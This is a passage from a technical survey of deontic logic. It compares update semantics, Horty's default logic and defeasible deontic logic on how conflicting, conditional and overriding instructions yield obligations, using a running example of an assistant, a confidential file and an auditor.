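The 1999 version replaces the ranks with two orderings, ≤ᵢ for ideality and ≤ₙ for normality. The formula w₁ ≤ᵢ w₂ means that w₁ is at least as good as w₂, and w₁ ≤ₙ w₂ means that w₁ is at least as normal as w₂. At the start, every world is at least as good and at least as normal as every other. An instruction creates a preference by removing ideality links. The instruction oblige(α|β) takes the most normal β-worlds where the agent complies and the most normal β-worlds where she doesn't, and removes every link that makes a world in the second set at least as good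 as a world in the first.

The ban removes the links that make worlds where the assistant sends the file at least as good as worlds where she keeps it. The links in the other direction remain, so keeping the file is strictly better. The auditor rule then removes these remaining links among the worlds where the auditor asks. Among those worlds, the ones where she sends the file and the ones where she keeps it are now incomparable. The update therefore fails a test requiring the best complying worlds to be better than the non-complying ones.

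The system treats this failure as a conflict and starts again from the state before the auditor rule. It ranks the worlds where the auditor asks as less normal than the others. Among these exceptional worlds, it restores the links that make sending at least as good as keeping, then removes the opposite links. Sending is now strictly better if the auditor asks. The ban still holds, because the most normal worlds on each side of the comparison are those where the auditor doesn't ask. If the test failed again, the result would be the absurd state.

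Both versions let the auditor rule override the ban. The ranked version keeps a link of rank 1 from sending to keeping in the worlds where the auditor asks, so an assistant who sends the file to the auditor still breaches a prima facie obligation. The 1999 version keeps no trace of the ban in those worlds. This fits the file example better, since an assistant who obeys the auditor rule has done nothing that calls for an apology, while someone who misses a birthday party may well owe one. An agent with both kinds of instruction would need a state with both ranks and a normality ordering, and *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* leaves open how to combine them.

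### Does the order of instructions matter?

Both papers use two definitions of validity. Under one, an argument is valid if updating the minimal state with each premise in the order given produces a state that accepts the conclusion. In the minimal state, no instruction has been issued and every world is open. By this definition, the ban and the auditor rule together entail the auditor rule only if the ban comes first.

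Willer's definition covers every possible starting state. That would be too strict here, because a starting state might already contain an exception for Fridays, and then "do not send the file" would not entail "do not send it on a Friday". Starting from the minimal state means assuming that the premises are the only instructions.

The other definition treats the premises as a set. It covers every order in which they could have arrived, except those whose final state no longer accepts all of them. A conclusion follows if every remaining order leads to a state that accepts it. For the ban and the auditor rule, only one order remains, with the ban first, so the auditor rule always overrides the ban. The system thus lets a more specific instruction override a more general one without comparing their conditions directly. This definition is also nonmonotonic, because the ban alone entails oblige(¬s|a),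 but adding the auditor rule removes that entailment.

Two contradictory instructions, such as "send it" and "do not send it", cannot both be accepted under any ordering of the options. Every conclusion therefore follows from them, because there are no orderings to check.

Some conflicts end in a tie whichever instruction comes first. Van der Torre and Tan mention a window that ought to be closed if it rains and open if the sun shines. Each instruction covers some cases the other does not, so each has some opposing links of rank 0 and gets rank 1. When it rains and the sun shines, the state accepts neither "close it" nor "open it". Recency settles a conflict only if the earlier instruction opposes the later one in every case the later one covers.

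Checking every order of the instructions takes a lot of computation. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* notes that the number of entailment problems is factorial in the number of premises and that the complexity of inference is very high. Three instructions can be ordered in six ways, and ten in 3,628,800. Facts don't add to the orders that need checking, because they have the same effect wherever they arrive.

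The set-based definition also discards information that an agent may need. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to send the file if the auditor asks, and a week later writes "do not send the file". She may be withdrawing the exception, or only stating the general rule late. The order-based definition gives a tie, which reflects the doubt but leaves the assistant without an answer. The set-based definition always keeps the exception, even if the manager meant to withdraw it.

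### What follows from a set of instructions

Van der Torre and Tan list which inference patterns hold for oblige in the ranked version, under the set-based definition.

| Pattern | Example | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening of the antecedent | From "do not send the file" to "do not send it on a Friday" | Yes, unless a stronger instruction conflicts |
| Conjunction | From "encrypt the file" and "log the transfer" to "encrypt the file and log the transfer" | Yes |
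| Deontic detachment | From "go" and "if you go, tell them" to "go and tell them" | Yes |
| Reinstatement | An overridden obligation returns when the one that overrode it is violated or overridden | Yes |
| Weakening of the consequent | From "mail the letter" to "mail or burn the letter" | No |
| Duty to avoid a conflict | From the ban and the auditor rule to "the auditor ought not to ask" | No |

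Strengthening of the antecedent, which had to be dropped from the dyadic logic, holds here by default, and only a conflicting instruction blocks it. The auditor rule does not concern Fridays, so "do not send it on a Friday" still follows from the ban when both are present. Strengthening also matters when the third instruction, "if you send it, encrypt it", is added. The state then accepts oblige(s ∧ e|a), so the assistant ought to send the file encrypted if the auditor asks.

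The odd duty that both the dyadic logic and Willer's ordering source produced is absent from the last row of the table. In van der Torre and Tan's system, the auditor rule only compares worlds where the auditor asks, so it gives no reason to prefer worlds where she doesn't.

This result is right for an auditor, who is free to ask, but less so when the agent controls the condition. Van der Torre and Tan say that an agent who can avoid a conflict should do so, and that some would make this duty a theorem. They leave it out of the logic and use a separate test for violations instead, under which agents who create the exceptional circumstances are not excused.

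Ross's paradox does not arise for oblige because weakening of the consequent fails. "Mail the letter" creates no preference for burning it over leaving it on the table, so the state does not accept "mail it or burn it" as an instruction.

Two separate instructions can also have a different effect from a single instruction to do both things. If one instruction is to encrypt the file and another is to log the transfer, encryption is still required when logging turns out to be impossible. A single instruction to do both does not require it, because it only ranks doing both above doing anything less. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, note the same difference in a related logic. Reading a combined instruction this way seems fair when someone says "send both parts of the contract" and would rather have neither than one, but it is too strict for most everyday instructions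 with "and" in them.

### When an overridden obligation comes back

Reinstatement is supposed to distinguish prima facie obligations from defeasible ones. Van der Torre and Tan illustrate it with a cottage that should have no fence, except that if there is a dog, there should be a white fence. Suppose there is a dog but a white fence is impossible. If the rule against fences is a prima facie obligation, it is reinstated, and there should be no fence. If it is merely defeasible, they say, it remains cancelled because there is a dog.

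A version of this case arises in the file example if the auditor rule is changed to "if the auditor asks, send the file encrypted", oblige(s ∧ e|a), and encryption is impossible. Reinstatement then implies that the assistant ought to keep the file, which is surely what a manager who cares about confidentiality would want.

Both sets of definitions give that result, but neither matches the papers' account of it. In the ranked version, the ban applies when encryption fails only because the new rule never overrode it. One way of violating the new rule is to send the file unencrypted, and under the ban that is no better than sending it encrypted. Some opposing links therefore have rank 0, and the system finds no conflict. The new rule gets only rank 1, and the state still accepts "if the auditor asks, do not send it" alongside it. Van der Torre and Tan acknowledge the underlying problem in a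 footnote, saying that an instruction of this form needs an additional test on preferred worlds before it can override a simpler one.

The 1999 version has such a test and finds the conflict. If the auditor asks, the rule makes sending the file encrypted the best option but leaves the order of the other options unchanged, so keeping the file still ranks above sending it unencrypted. The state therefore accepts oblige(¬s|a ∧ ¬e), "if the auditor asks and the file is not encrypted, do not send it". This is reinstatement, which *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* says its obligations lack. The paper reports the same order for a cottage next to a cliff that should have a white fence: a white fence is best, then no fence, then a fence of another colour. In cases like these, both versions bring the old obligation back and differ only in whether they detect the conflict.

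### Why "oblige" needs a partner

Without weakening, neither version supports the natural inference from "Jones ought to go and tell his neighbours" to "Jones ought to tell them". In both, the state accepts oblige(h ∧ t) but not oblige t, because among the worlds where Jones stays at home, it ranks those where he doesn't tell them above those where he does. The 1999 paper therefore adds a second operator, ideal(α|β), "ideally α is done if β is". It is a test, like "might", and a state passes it if the best β-worlds satisfy α. The test finds these worlds by comparing the most normal β-worlds where α holds with the most normal ones where it doesn't.

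*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* explains why a single operator cannot do both jobs. Suppose that oblige allowed weakening as well as strengthening.

1. Do not send the file.
2. Therefore, do not send the file encrypted. (Weakening: not sending it implies not sending it encrypted.)
3. Therefore, if you send the file, do not send it encrypted. (Strengthening.)

This contradicts the instruction to encrypt the file if she sends it. The paradox of gentle murder has the same form. In Chisholm's case, "go and tell them" weakens to "tell them", which strengthens to "if you do not go, tell them". Each derivation starts from an obligation and ends with an instruction for what to do once that obligation has been violated.

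Van der Torre and Tan solve the problem by allowing both principles but fixing their order. Strengthening and conjunction belong to one phase of reasoning and weakening to a later one, and a derivation cannot return to the earlier phase. The assistant may conclude that ideally she does not send the file encrypted, but she may not then apply this conclusion to the case where she has sent it.

The later phase also includes reasoning by cases, which causes similar trouble if strengthening is allowed to follow it. Suppose we ought to disarm if there will be a war, and also if there will not. Reasoning by cases, we conclude that we ought to disarm regardless. By strengthening, we can then conclude that we ought to disarm even if there will be peace exactly when we are armed. But under that condition, staying armed would obviously be better.

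*Two-Phase Deontic Logic* justifies the two phases independently of their role in blocking the paradoxes. In one of its logics, each derived obligation carries a record of what it would take to fulfil the obligations it came from. A step is allowed only if it is possible to fulfil the new obligation together with each of those earlier ones, though not necessarily with all of them at once. The paper proves that any conclusion reachable under this condition can also be reached by doing all the strengthening before any weakening. The condition is plausible because nobody should derive from "do not send the file" an instruction that she can only follow by sending it.

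The phases correspond to two uses of an ordering of worlds. Issuing an obligation with *oblige* builds the ordering by comparing all the relevant worlds, while *ideal* depends only on the best worlds in the finished ordering. Van der Torre and Tan compare this distinction to Veltman's treatment of default rules, in which "normally" changes a state and "presumably" tests it.

A starred version, ideal*, applies the same test only to the open worlds in W*. After Chisholm's four sentences, the state accepts both ideal t and ideal* ¬t. Ideally Jones tells his neighbours he is coming, but given that he is staying at home, it is best that he not tell them. These conclusions don't conflict because they concern different sets of worlds, and the state still accepts oblige h. In the file example, once the auditor has asked, the state accepts ideal* s, which expresses that the assistant now has a duty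 to send the file. Neither ideal nor ideal* expresses that the auditor ought not to ask.

A sentence with oblige issues a norm, and one with ideal* expresses an ought-judgment. Won arrived at much the same division in 2021. In her system, also modelled on Veltman's, an "ought" that states a rule refines the ordering, while an "ought" that states a judgment tests the best open worlds. She objects that theories with an ordering source, including Willer's, do not explain how that source forms and grows. Her system does explain this, but it leaves out exceptions, which the 1998 and 1999 papers already include. She expects that they could be added from Veltman's treatment of defaults.

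### What the language leaves out

Willer complains that van der Torre and Tan give no compositional account of "ought" under negation. Such an account would derive the meaning of "it is not the case that you ought to send it" from the meanings of "not" and "ought". In their 1998 language, a sentence is either a plain factual sentence or a single oblige(α|β), so you can't put "not" or any other operator in front of oblige, or join two obligations with "or".

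The complaint is correct, and the gap matters in practice because neither version can process a manager's instruction such as "you don't have to encrypt it" or "you may send it". *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* discusses permission only in its closing remarks. It distinguishes the mere absence of a prohibition from explicit permission, and refers to another paper by the same authors for an operator that expresses explicit permission.

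Adding negation is harder in this system than in Willer's. His rule for negation subtracts one set of worlds from another, which works because his states are sets. A deontic state here also contains an ordering, and it is unclear what subtracting one ordering from another would mean for an instruction. Instructions themselves may be part of the difficulty, since "Close the door" changes what someone ought to do, but there is no obvious change that its negation should make. Tests would be easier to negate. A negated ideal could pass whenever ideal fails, although the 1999 language does not include it.

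Van der Torre and Tan propose a different extension that adds a descriptive operator O alongside oblige. A formula such as [oblige α]Oα would then mean that after someone issues the obligation to do α, it is true that α ought to be done. Tomoyuki Yamada's logic of commands uses formulas of this kind.

Willer also objects that oblige(α|β) treats the conditional as a primitive. The "if" in "if you send the file, encrypt it" is then part of the operator, and nothing connects it with the "if" in "if it rains, the streets get wet". Willer derives conditional obligations from separate rules for "if" and "ought", which is a better account of English. But his rule for "if" is a test, so it cannot be used to issue a conditional instruction. Won also keeps the two-place operators, and her system, like van der Torre and Tan's, has no compound oughts.

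## Obligations as conclusions of default rules

Default logic keeps the manager's instructions as rules instead of turning them into a ranking of worlds. Raymond Reiter introduced it in 1980 as a theory of reasoning from generalizations that have exceptions, and other logicians later applied it to obligations.

A *default rule* is a rule whose conclusion may be drawn unless something blocks it. Cassano, Areces and Castro (2018), in *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules*, divide it into a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent. A reasoner who has established the prerequisite may conclude the consequent, as long as the justification is consistent with everything else she concludes. In a normal default, such as "birds fly", the justification is the same as the consequent. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety flies,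 but must give this up on learning that Tweety cannot fly.

An *extension* is a set of conclusions that a reasoner could settle on after applying as many defaults as she consistently can. There may be more than one. Thomason (2012), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of John Horty's book of the same title, retells Reiter's standard example. We know only that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and we have the defaults that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension but not in the other, and nothing in the logic determines which extension to accept.

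### Van Fraassen on moral conflict

Horty's work on obligations grew out of an account of moral conflict that Bas van Fraassen published in 1973. Van Fraassen argued that a logic should not rule out moral dilemmas in advance, as axiom D does. But dropping D is not enough, because conflicting obligations still combine into one that is impossible to fulfill.

Never combining obligations would prevent this, but it would also block good inferences. In *Contextual Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan discuss a shopper who ought to buy apples or pears and ought not to buy apples. It follows that she ought to buy pears, but only if the two obligations are combined.

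Van Fraassen starts from the set of imperatives in force and gives each possible world a *score*, the set of imperatives it fulfils. It ought to be that p if some p-world's score is not included in the score of any ¬p-world. A world where the shopper buys only pears fulfils both of her imperatives. Every world without pears violates at least one of them, so she ought to buy pears. Suppose instead that the imperatives are "send it" and "do not send it". Each world fulfils exactly one of them, so both Os and O¬s are true. O(s ∧ ¬s) is false, since no world makes s ∧ ¬s true.

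Horty noticed that default logic gives the same results as van Fraassen's account. If we write each imperative as a normal default with no prerequisite, an extension contains whatever follows from a maximal set of imperatives that can all be fulfilled together. Then p is an obligation in van Fraassen's sense exactly when some extension contains p. Van Fraassen only sketched his proposal, whereas default logic already had a developed theory of conditional rules and exceptions. Horty (2014), in *Deontic Modals*, also connects the default treatment of conflicts with the classical semantics for "ought".

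### Horty's definitions

Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* describes a theory with three components: a set of facts W, a set of normal defaults D, and a priority order < on D. A default X ⇝ Y means "if X, then by default Y", and δ < δ′ means that δ′ is stronger than δ. Some pairs of defaults may be unranked. Priorities can come from specificity, reliability, authority or the agent's own reasoning.

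The manager's three instructions become three defaults, where ⊤ again stands for an empty condition:

- The ban: ⊤ ⇝ ¬s
- The auditor rule: a ⇝ s
- The encryption rule: s ⇝ e

A *scenario* S is any subset of the defaults. We can think of it as the rules the assistant has decided to rely on. Horty defines four properties that a default can have relative to S.

- It is *triggered* if its premise follows from W and the conclusions of the defaults in S.
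- It is *conflicted* if the negation of its conclusion follows from W and the conclusions of the defaults in S.
- It is *defeated* if some triggered default is stronger and has a contradictory conclusion.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

Horty calls the premise of a triggered default a reason. Once the auditor asks, her request is a reason to send the file, even if the assistant decides to rely on the ban.

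A scenario is *stable* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. The table shows this test applied after the auditor has asked, so W = {a}.

| Scenario | Binding defaults with no priorities | Binding defaults if the auditor rule outranks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Ban, auditor rule | Auditor rule |
| Ban | Ban | None |
| Auditor rule | Auditor rule, encryption rule | Auditor rule, encryption rule |
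| Auditor rule, encryption rule | Auditor rule, encryption rule | Auditor rule, encryption rule |
| Ban, auditor rule | None | None |

Without priorities, two scenarios are stable: one in which the assistant relies on the ban and withholds the file, and one in which she sends it encrypted. If the auditor rule is ranked highest, only the second is stable, because the auditor rule defeats the ban. The three subsets not shown in the table are unstable in both columns. Before the auditor asks, the only stable scenario contains just the ban, whatever the priorities.

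This is the result we wanted for the first change, including the duty to encrypt. The theory also does not imply that the auditor ought not to ask, because a default only takes us from its premise to its conclusion and we cannot reason backwards from "do not send" to "no request".

Stability is almost enough to pick out the right scenarios, but it allows rules to support themselves. Horty gives the example of a theory with no facts and only one default, A ⇝ A. The scenario containing that default is stable, because the default supplies its own premise. Something similar could happen if the manager said "if you send the file, encrypt it" and "if you encrypt the file, send it". Relying on both rules would be stable, although nobody has given the assistant any reason to do either.

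A *proper* scenario must therefore also be grounded, meaning that its defaults can be ordered so that the premise of each follows from the facts and the conclusions of earlier defaults. Both stable scenarios in the file example are grounded, because the ban needs no premise, and the auditor's request triggers the auditor rule, whose conclusion triggers the encryption rule. An extension is everything that follows from W and the conclusions of a proper scenario.

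Some theories have no proper scenario. Take the defaults ⊤ ⇝ A and A ⇝ ¬A, with the second stronger. If we don't rely on the first, nothing conflicts with it or defeats it, so it is binding. If we do, it triggers the second, which defeats it. Horty considers restricting the rules to prevent such loops, generalizing the definition with tools from the theory of truth, or accepting that some theories have no proper scenario. He calls the last option benign for someone who accepts only what every extension contains. That assessment seems too generous for obligations, because if a theory has no extensions, every proposition is trivially in all of them, and so everything is obligatory. Cassano and colleagues instead use Łukaszewicz's definition of extension, on which every theory has at least one.

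### Reading off an "ought"

If there are several proper scenarios, we can derive obligations in two ways. On the *credulous* reading, Op holds if p is in at least one extension. On the *sceptical* reading, p must be in all of them.

In the file example without priorities, the credulous reading gives both Os and O¬s. It also gives O(s ∧ e), because sending and encrypting belong to the same scenario, but not O(s ∧ ¬s), because no extension contains both s and ¬s. Obligations thus combine when one scenario supports them all, which is how van Fraassen's account avoided impossible obligations while keeping the conclusion about the pears.

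The sceptical reading gives the disjunctive obligation to withhold the file or send it encrypted, which amounts to "do not send it unencrypted", but it gives neither Os nor O¬s. Thomason reports that Horty defends both readings as viable and rejects the usual arguments that real moral conflicts are impossible.

The sceptical reading is the safer guide for the assistant because she can always comply with what it requires, but it leaves open which of the two things she should do. Thomason raises the same difficulty about planning, where an agent has to choose one specific plan. The parts that several good plans share may not form a coherent plan, so he thinks neither reading is appropriate there.

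The two extensions contain the disjunctive obligation "do not send it unencrypted" for different reasons. In one the file is not sent, and in the other it is encrypted. Horty calls a conclusion that follows by different arguments in different extensions a *floating conclusion*. Most logicians who have discussed floating conclusions think a sceptic should accept them, but Horty disagrees.

In his counterexample, you want to pay a deposit on a yacht, but you will lose the deposit unless you inherit half a million dollars. Each of your parents has that amount. Your brother says that your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister says that your mother is leaving her money to her and your father is leaving his to you. Both siblings are normally reliable, and on either account you will inherit half a million. But they contradict each other about both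 parents, and both may be wrong, so it would be rash to pay the deposit.

In other cases the inference looks fine. Horty takes an example from Henry Prakken, about a man born in Holland who has a Norwegian name. We can't tell whether he is Dutch or Norwegian, but he is presumably one or the other. Horty leaves open how to tell which cases are good.

When instructions conflict, it seems to matter whether at least one of them is valid. Suppose one manager says "ship the parts to Leeds, not York" and another of equal rank says "ship them to York, not Leeds". If one of them must have the authority to decide, the parts ought to be shipped to Leeds or York. If both may be working from a cancelled order, it would be better to ask before shipping anything.

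### Arguing about priorities

In the basic theory, the priorities are given. But people often argue about priorities, and Horty extends the theory to represent these arguments. Statements such as "the auditor rule is stronger than the ban" become sentences of the language, so they can appear among the facts or as conclusions of defaults. W also contains axioms that make < a strict order. Each scenario then has its own priority order, given by the priority statements that follow from W together with the scenario's conclusions. A scenario is proper if it passes the earlier tests under its own order.

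Suppose the office has two general policies. Under the first, exceptions outrank general rules, so the auditor rule is stronger than the ban. Under the second, confidentiality outranks everything else, so the ban is stronger. A third policy, from the legal department, ranks the first above the second. All three are defaults. After the auditor has asked, the only proper scenario contains the first and third policies together with the auditor rule and the encryption rule. The assistant can therefore derive the ranking assumed in the table above. Horty's own example likewise adds two priority rules to the Nixon case and a third to decide between them.

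This makes it possible to represent "later instructions beat earlier ones" as a policy with its own exceptions. It does not settle what a ranking implies in every case, and logicians still disagree about the order puzzle, in which three ranked orders interact.

### Ignoring an instruction

A rule can stop supporting its conclusion even when no stronger rule supports the opposite one. Suppose an object looks red to you. If a reliable friend says that it isn't red, you have a stronger reason to think it isn't. If you instead learn that you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, the object's appearance no longer counts as evidence, but you have no reason to think it is some other colour. Epistemologists call the second case *undercutting*.

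The same thing happens in practical reasoning. Horty borrows a case from Joseph Raz in which Colin has to decide whether to send his son to a private school. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests in making the decision. The damage to public education would normally be a reason against the school, but the promise excludes it from consideration.

Horty represents this with a predicate, Out. If Out(δ) follows from the facts and a scenario's conclusions, the default δ is *excluded* in that scenario and cannot be triggered there. Because an exclusion is itself the conclusion of a default, another default can exclude that one. In the colour example, a second drug could be an antidote to the first, and the object's appearance would again count as evidence of its colour.

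Let m mean that the manager has written "ignore what I said about the auditor". The message corresponds to the default m ⇝ Out(auditor rule). If the auditor has asked and the message has arrived, the only proper scenario contains the ban and the message's default, so the assistant ought to withhold the file. The auditor rule stays in D, and a further message could reinstate it.

Several philosophers, among them Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder, have treated exclusion as an extreme case of low weight. Horty once gave a formal theory of this kind, in which a default is excluded when its priority falls below some threshold. On such a theory, anything weaker than an excluded default is excluded too. This can be wrong, as in the file example, where the ban is weaker than the auditor rule but should survive when the manager excludes that rule. Horty makes the same point with an example in which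 a captain orders an action, a major forbids it and a colonel says to ignore the major, so the captain's order stands.

Horty also gives an example with the same structure in which the threshold view is right. A first mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, and a second, more reliable one claims to have disproved it. A third, more reliable still, says that the second is too unreliable to be trusted. If so, we shouldn't trust the first either. For cases like this, Horty adds to W the statement that any default weaker than an excluded one is also excluded.

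His definitions also allow a weak default to exclude a strong one. This may be right for evidence, where an unreliable witness can sometimes cast doubt on a better one, but it is worrying for orders. A clerk could cancel the manager's auditor rule by writing "ignore it". Horty tentatively suggests protecting the stronger rule by making its conclusion include both "send the file" and "this rule is not excluded".

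This works only in part. The scenario that relies on the manager's protected rule is proper, but so is the one that relies on the clerk's note. In the second scenario, the note excludes the manager's rule, so the rule isn't triggered and cannot defeat the note. Making the protection a separate default, also stronger than the clerk's note, solves the problem. The note does not exclude this default, so the default defeats the note in any scenario that relies on the note.

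Exclusion also makes it harder to say what a cautious agent would do. Thomason notes that a reasoner who refuses to use any default below a certain level of confidence can draw conclusions that a less sceptical one would not. Suppose the assistant disregards the message "ignore what I said about the auditor" because she doubts that it came from the manager. The auditor rule then still applies, so her caution leads her to send a confidential file.

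### Adding an instruction

A new instruction is a new default. If the manager now writes "send it", we add ⊤ ⇝ s to D and compute the proper scenarios again. Suppose D previously contained only the ban. The old theory had one proper scenario, in which the assistant withholds the file, and the new theory adds a second, in which she sends it. On the credulous reading she keeps the old obligation and acquires a conflicting one, while on the sceptical reading she loses the old obligation and gains none. If the new default outranks the ban, her only obligation is to send the file.

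The theory describes the situation before and after the message but has no operation for the message itself. In van der Torre and Tan's ranked system, the state in which an instruction arrives determines its rank, whereas this theory needs someone to supply a priority or a policy from which the agent can derive one. The theory also represents a manager who has added an instruction the same way as one who gave all her instructions at once, unless we record the history among the facts.

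Thomason points to a related gap: Horty's theory begins once an agent has defaults and doesn't explain how she acquires them. Legislators can draft a set of regulations, but individuals have to learn many of their rules from cases. It is then unclear whether a case that doesn't fit a rule is an exception to it or evidence against it. The assistant faces a version of this problem if the manager tells her to send one confidential file, since the instruction might be a single exception to the ban or might show that the ban no longer applies.

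### Do facts become obligations?

In 2017 André Fuhrmann argued in the journal *Erkenntnis* that Horty's approach works only for the simplest default theories and in particular fails for conditional obligations. For example, suppose the assistant sends the file although nobody has asked for it, so W = {s}. The ban is conflicted and drops out, an instance of the drowning problem. The encryption rule is triggered, and the only proper scenario contains just that rule. Its extension contains e, so the assistant ought to encrypt the file, which is the right result. But the extension also contains s, because it includes all the facts. On either reading, it follows that she ought to send the file simply because she does send it, even though the manager has forbidden it.

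Conditional obligations have the same problem if we evaluate O(x|y) by adding y to the facts and checking whether x follows, because every sentence of the form "if y, then it ought to be that y" comes out true. The problem also arises in the ranking semantics, where the best y-worlds are all y-worlds, so O(y|y) holds. Kendrick (2024) even uses default logic to solve the "if p, ought p" problem.

Fuhrmann mentions an anonymous referee's suggestion for avoiding the problem, which is to leave the facts out of the extensions. But then the consequence relation is no longer reflexive (premises do not always follow from themselves), and Fuhrmann assumes that it must be. Reflexivity is a reasonable requirement for a logic of belief, but it is much less clear why a relation that leads from facts and instructions to obligations should return the facts.

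However, we cannot leave out all the facts. Emailing a file is a way of sending it, and the assistant needs this fact to get from "do not send it" to "do not email it". We have to keep the facts that hold whatever anyone does and leave out those that depend on what people happen to do. Cassano and colleagues make this kind of distinction with an operator for what holds in every world. In their version of gentle murder, they apply the operator to "killing gently is killing" but not to "John kills his mother".

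Fuhrmann prefers default rules whose conclusions are formulas of standard deontic logic. Cassano and colleagues develop a logic of this type, with priorities and a proof procedure. The ban becomes ⊤ ⇝ O¬s, the auditor rule a ⇝ Os and the encryption rule s ⇝ Oe. When the assistant sends the file without a request, the single extension contains s, O¬s and Oe. Sending the file is a fact and no longer an obligation, and the assistant ought to encrypt.

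The gentle murder paradox remains a problem. Cassano and colleagues show that, on the credulous reading, their logic still derives "John ought to kill his mother" from "John ought to kill his mother gently". Horty's theory gives the same bad result if only the changeable facts are left out, because "he kills her gently" entails "he kills her".

The deontic version also loses the ability to chain instructions. When the auditor asks and her rule has priority, it yields Os, but the encryption rule applies only once s is a fact. The assistant learns that she ought to send the file, but learns nothing about encryption until she has sent it. Horty's theory avoids this gap because it treats "send" as a conclusion that can trigger further rules, just as a fact would. The same feature also turns facts into obligations.

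We can restore the chain by adding the default ⊤ ⇝ O(s → e), from which Oe follows once Os does. We still need s ⇝ Oe for cases where the assistant sends the file without permission. The English sentence "if you send it, encrypt it" thus needs two formal rules, one for planning and one for what has already happened. These correspond to the two translations of Chisholm's conditionals in the standard system. Guido Governatori's defeasible deontic logic separates facts from obligations in the rules themselves.

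## Obligations proved from rules with exceptions

Donald Nute introduced defeasible logic in the 1980s, and Governatori and others later added obligations and permissions to it. Its rules allow exceptions, as Horty's defaults do, but the agent tries to prove one conclusion at a time instead of looking for sets of rules that she could rely on together. To prove a conclusion, she has to deal with every rule that supports the opposite.

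### The parts of a theory

A theory in the basic logic has five parts, which Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates with birds.

- *Facts* are beyond dispute: Tweety is an emu.
- *Strict rules*, written A → p, have no exceptions: emus are birds.
- *Defeasible rules*, written A ⇒ p, hold unless something defeats them: birds fly.
- *Defeaters* can block a conclusion but never support one: if an animal is heavy, it might not be able to fly. Knowing that Tweety is heavy stops us from concluding that he flies, but it does not let us conclude that he doesn't.
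- The *superiority relation*, written >, ranks rules with opposite conclusions. "Birds with broken wings do not fly" is superior to "birds fly".

The superiority relation may not contain cycles, and it affects only rules whose conclusions contradict each other. The relation is an input to the logic, whether it comes from recency, specificity or rank. A strict rule's conclusion is certain only when its premises are certain. If the premises are defeasible conclusions, an opposing rule can defeat the strict rule like any other.

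The deontic version used here comes from Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, who leave out strict rules to keep the definitions short. They mark each defeasible rule as producing either an obligation (⇒ₒ) or a permission (⇒ₚ). The manager's three instructions become:

- The ban: ⇒ₒ ¬s
- The auditor rule: a ⇒ₒ s
- The encryption rule: s ⇒ₒ e

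If a is a fact and nothing blocks the auditor rule, we can derive Os, "the assistant ought to send the file". We never derive s itself, so obligations and facts remain separate. A premise can be a plain fact like s or a deontic statement like Os, but a conclusion is always a single atom or its negation, marked as obligatory or permitted.

### What counts as a proof

A proof is a finite list of lines. The line +∂ₒ q means we have proved q to be obligatory. The line −∂ₒ q means we have refuted this by showing that it cannot be proved. A rule is *applicable* if all its plain premises are facts and earlier lines establish all its deontic premises. It is *discarded* if some plain premise is not a fact or an earlier line refutes a deontic premise.

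We may write +∂ₒ q if Oq is one of the given facts. Otherwise three conditions must hold:

1. None of O¬q, ¬Oq and P¬q is a given fact.
2. Some obligation rule with the conclusion q is applicable.
3. Every rule with the conclusion ¬q is either discarded or inferior to some applicable rule for q.

Permission rules and defeaters can also attack under condition 3, and then only an obligation rule can defeat them. The condition for −∂ₒ q reverses these requirements. For example, we may write −∂ₒ q if there is an applicable rule for ¬q and no applicable rule for q is superior to it.

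The rule that beats an attacker need not be the one that satisfied condition 2. In Maher's example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, two reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, two reasons not to. If the monotreme rule beats the egg-laying rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule, the platypus is a mammal, even though neither winning rule beats both opposing rules. Logicians call this *team defeat*.

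### The auditor's request, line by line

Before the auditor asks, the set of facts is empty. We discard the auditor rule because a is not a fact, and nothing else opposes the ban, so we can write +∂ₒ ¬s. Because an unrecorded request counts as no request, the assistant doesn't first have to establish that the auditor has *not* asked, as she did when we wrote the exception into Willer's ordering source.

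When the auditor asks, a becomes a fact, but the encryption rule still has no effect because it applies only once s is a fact. To let the assistant plan ahead, we add a planning rule, Os ⇒ₒ e, "if you ought to send it, encrypt it". The encryption instruction therefore needs two rules, as it did with default rules that have deontic conclusions.

Suppose the auditor rule is superior to the ban. To prove +∂ₒ s, we check the three conditions. No given fact excludes it. The auditor rule is applicable, since a is a fact. The only rule for ¬s is the ban, which is also applicable, but the auditor rule is superior to it. The table gives the rest of the derivation and shows what happens if neither rule is superior.

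| Conclusion tested | Auditor rule superior to the ban | No superiority |
|---|---|---|
| s | +∂ₒ s: the auditor rule is applicable and beats the ban | −∂ₒ s: the ban is applicable and nothing beats it |
| ¬s | −∂ₒ ¬s: the auditor rule is applicable and the ban does not beat it | −∂ₒ ¬s: the auditor rule is applicable and the ban does not beat it |
| e | +∂ₒ e: Os makes the planning rule applicable, and no rule opposes it | −∂ₒ e: s is not a fact and Os is refuted, so both rules for e are discarded |

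With the superiority relation, the assistant ought to send the file encrypted. Without it, neither "send" nor "do not send" is provable, and she has no obligation either way. It does not follow in either case that the auditor ought not to ask, because no rule has ¬a as its conclusion.

If she instead sends the file unasked, s is the only fact. The ban then yields O¬s and the encryption rule yields Oe. O¬s and s do not contradict each other, so O¬s remains a conclusion even though she has violated it. In Horty's theory, "she ought to send the file" replaced it.

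### One answer instead of several

Default logic gave two stable scenarios for the unranked ban and auditor rule. In *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (2012), Maher traces the difference between default logic and defeasible logic to how they apply rules. A default can be used whatever the other defaults are, so with one default for p and one for ¬p we may use either, whereas in defeasible logic the two rules block each other. Maher therefore calls default logic credulous and defeasible logics sceptical.

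Horty's sceptical reading still gave the assistant the duty to withhold the file or send it encrypted. Defeasible logic cannot express that duty because its conclusions contain no "or". Under this logic, before the assistant sends the file, she has no duty that rules out sending it unencrypted. After she sends it, she ought to encrypt it if she still can.

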